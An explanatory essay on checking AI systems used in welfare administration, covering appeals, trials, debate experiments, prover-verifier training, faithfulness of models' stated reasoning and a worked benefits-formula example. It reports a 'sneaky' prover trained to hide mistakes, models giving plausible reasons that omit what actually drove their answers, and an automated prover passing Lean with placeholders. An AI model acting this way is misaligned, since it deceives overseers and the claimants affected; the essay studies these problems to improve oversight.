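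Appeals draw on what claimants know about themselves, so they can catch mistakes that no auditor would see. But they start after the harm, and they put the burden on the person who suffered it. If an agency wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten appeals, it hears from about 30 of them and from none of the people it wrongly paid. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) grades appeals from 0 to 3: 0 for a merely formal procedure, 1 for one that leaves the costs to the recipient, 2 for an effective one that suspends sanctions during the review, and 3 for an effective one in which the state bears the cost of its errors. A procedure that earns a 3 gives the agency a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

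A trial period tests a system's effects on real people while few of them depend on it. It can mislead if behaviour changes later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits, so a short trial would have measured a temporary effect. A trial also needs to be reversible. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, says that any delegation to AI should be easy to reverse, because organisations under pressure to produce more keep delegating more. An agency that dismisses its caseworkers during a trial cannot easily return to its old process if the system fails.

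Finally, someone can have the authority to stop a system without proving it wrong. The agency might let its head of casework halt the model whenever refusals reach twice last year's rate, and restart it only after the vendor has explained the rise. This protects people from faults that nobody can diagnose, but it will sometimes halt a system that works well and make claimants wait longer. People may also have this authority formally but not use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says real oversight requires that people who overrule a system don't lose their careers for slowing output. A public register of algorithms states that caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may see Avola as simply applying the law.

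### Debate before a judge

Another model can also help people check an answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers while a human or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped each system could expose the other's false claims, so the judge would only have to settle the point in dispute.

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see but the debaters could quote. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer, called consultancy. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. But the debaters also gave the judges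 evidence they lacked. When judges could see all the material, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder case with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The last column shows how many points higher the judge scored with a critic than without one, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

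| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The three large gains came where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique, with no further argument, gave nearly all the benefit, so the method would need much less computation.

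In the main experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people without expert knowledge acted as judges, choosing between two statements about a scientific or technical development. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic version of the debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

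These gains are less impressive than they look, because a group that starts at 41.3% could improve just by guessing at random between the two options, which would give 50% on average. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing. Debate moved people away from false beliefs, but a public body couldn't rely on judges who are wrong about 42% of the time.

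AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case in a group, those in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In more diverse groups, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer, which is a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

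### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Engineers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

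As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore makes honest work easier to check, but also produces a model good at hiding mistakes. It reduces accuracy too, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model in the earlier work solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers.

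Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers, so the method depends on the verifier to reject them.

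Both projects used problems with known answers for training, but there is no known answer to whether a family deserves more housing support than its neighbours.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A translated solution isn't the solver's own reasoning, but in mathematics a reader can check the argument regardless of what produced it. The difference matters when an overseer reads a model's reasoning to find out why the model did something, which is tempting because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer.

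In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models often chose A for the next question even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but in September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

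A caseworker can still check whether the housing model's stated reasons are true. But she can confirm that a claimant's income is above the limit without knowing whether it caused the refusal. The model might have based the refusal on the claimant's postcode and then given the income as an acceptable reason. Each file would look fine, and the effect of postcode would appear only if someone compared refusals across many postcodes.

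### People who know enough to check

Somebody has to think of making that comparison and recognise the answer. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that a society becomes less able to inspect AI systems when it loses people who understand the subject. Park writes about mathematics in the United States, where universities have cut doctoral places and the government has withdrawn grants. Park regards understanding as an ability that trained people have and pass on; books can preserve theorems but not the judgement needed to use them.

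One of Park's examples is a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. When they took it apart, they found that the network used a technique called the Fourier transform to treat addition as rotation around a circle. They recognised this only because they already knew the technique. In another case, an automated system tried to write a formal version of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. It filled gaps in the mathematics with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing, and people had to know the subject to see the problem.

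Park recommends public institutions with their own access to models, data and experiments, staffed by experts who don't depend on the companies they assess. Park would also require AI systems to state the claims that matter most to a decision in a form a computer can check, but concedes that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. The essay doesn't measure whether oversight has already worsened, and its evidence comes from one field in one country. But the argument applies easily to the housing agency, which tests its model by having senior caseworkers decide claims again. If the agency stops training caseworkers because the model does most of their work, it will eventually have nobody who can run the test.

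In *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala uses the title phrase to describe important public decisions that nobody, including the AI system's engineers, can fully explain. He argues that checking whether outcomes are accurate and fair is no longer enough, and that governments should also regulate the process that produces them. He calls for audits that regulators are equipped to carry out, meaningful explanations for the people affected, and laws that say who is responsible for a system's errors. He also proposes "intelligence symmetry", which means using AI to scrutinise AI and giving more people access to the tools to do so.

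An agency can meet the demand for explanations by giving its grounds for a decision instead of explaining how the model works. Intelligence symmetry is less reliable. The debate experiments suggest that a weaker model often can't judge a stronger one, and Jeannot warned that models with similar training may miss the same mistakes. Marwala's short article doesn't say how regulators would deal with either problem.

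### Approving a change to a benefits formula

A hypothetical decision shows how these checks fit together. The housing agency pays each household €600 a month minus 30% of its income. An AI model has simulated millions of alternatives and recommends €700 minus 40% of income, which it predicts will keep spending the same and leave fewer households behind on rent. Nobody can follow the simulation. To keep the numbers simple, the agency's 10,000 households have only three levels of income.

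| Monthly income | Households | Current payment | Proposed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 4,000 | €450 | €500 |
| €1,000 | 2,000 | €300 | €300 |
| €1,500 | 4,000 | €150 | €100 |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists criticality, reversibility and verifiability among the characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an AI. These terms refer to how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily anyone can check the result. All three differ for each part of the proposal.

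Anyone can check the claim about spending by adding up the payments, which come to €3 million a month under either formula. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the agency overspends for a month or two and goes back to the old formula. The calculation assumes that incomes stay the same, but under the new formula a household that earns another €100 keeps €60 of it instead of €70, so some people might work less and need more support.

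The agency could also ask a second model to look for households that the formula would treat badly. It might find that a new claimant with an income of €1,750 would get nothing instead of €75, and would also lose free school meals if the council gives them only to families on housing support. An official can confirm this with a calculator and a phone call. The model could still miss other cases.

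The prediction about rent is much harder to check, and a mistake could lead to evictions, which the agency can't undo. It could try the new formula on 1,000 random households for six months. About 400 of them would lose €50 a month, and repaying them all would cost at most 400 × 50 × 6 = €120,000. But if 10% of similar households on the old formula fall behind on their rent, a trial this small would probably miss a rise to 12%. Among all 4,000 households on €1,500, that rise would put 80 more behind on their rent. A larger trial would be more likely to detect the rise but would put more people at risk.

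Topping up every reduced payment during the trial would protect these households, but then the trial wouldn't test what happens when they lose money. A reasonable compromise is to restore a household's old payment and repay the difference as soon as it misses any rent. The agency should also set a limit on arrears in advance and let a named official end the trial if arrears reach that limit, even if no one can find a fault in the simulation.

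No trial can show whether it is fair to take €50 from a household on €1,500 and give it to one on €500. Legislators can debate that in public without understanding the simulation, because the formula fits on one line. The agency can also tell each household why its payment changed. It could approve the trial on these terms, but not yet the full change. If the model had proposed a neural network that set each payment separately, the agency could still add up the payments and count the households that lost money, but it could not tell a family why its support had fallen by €50.
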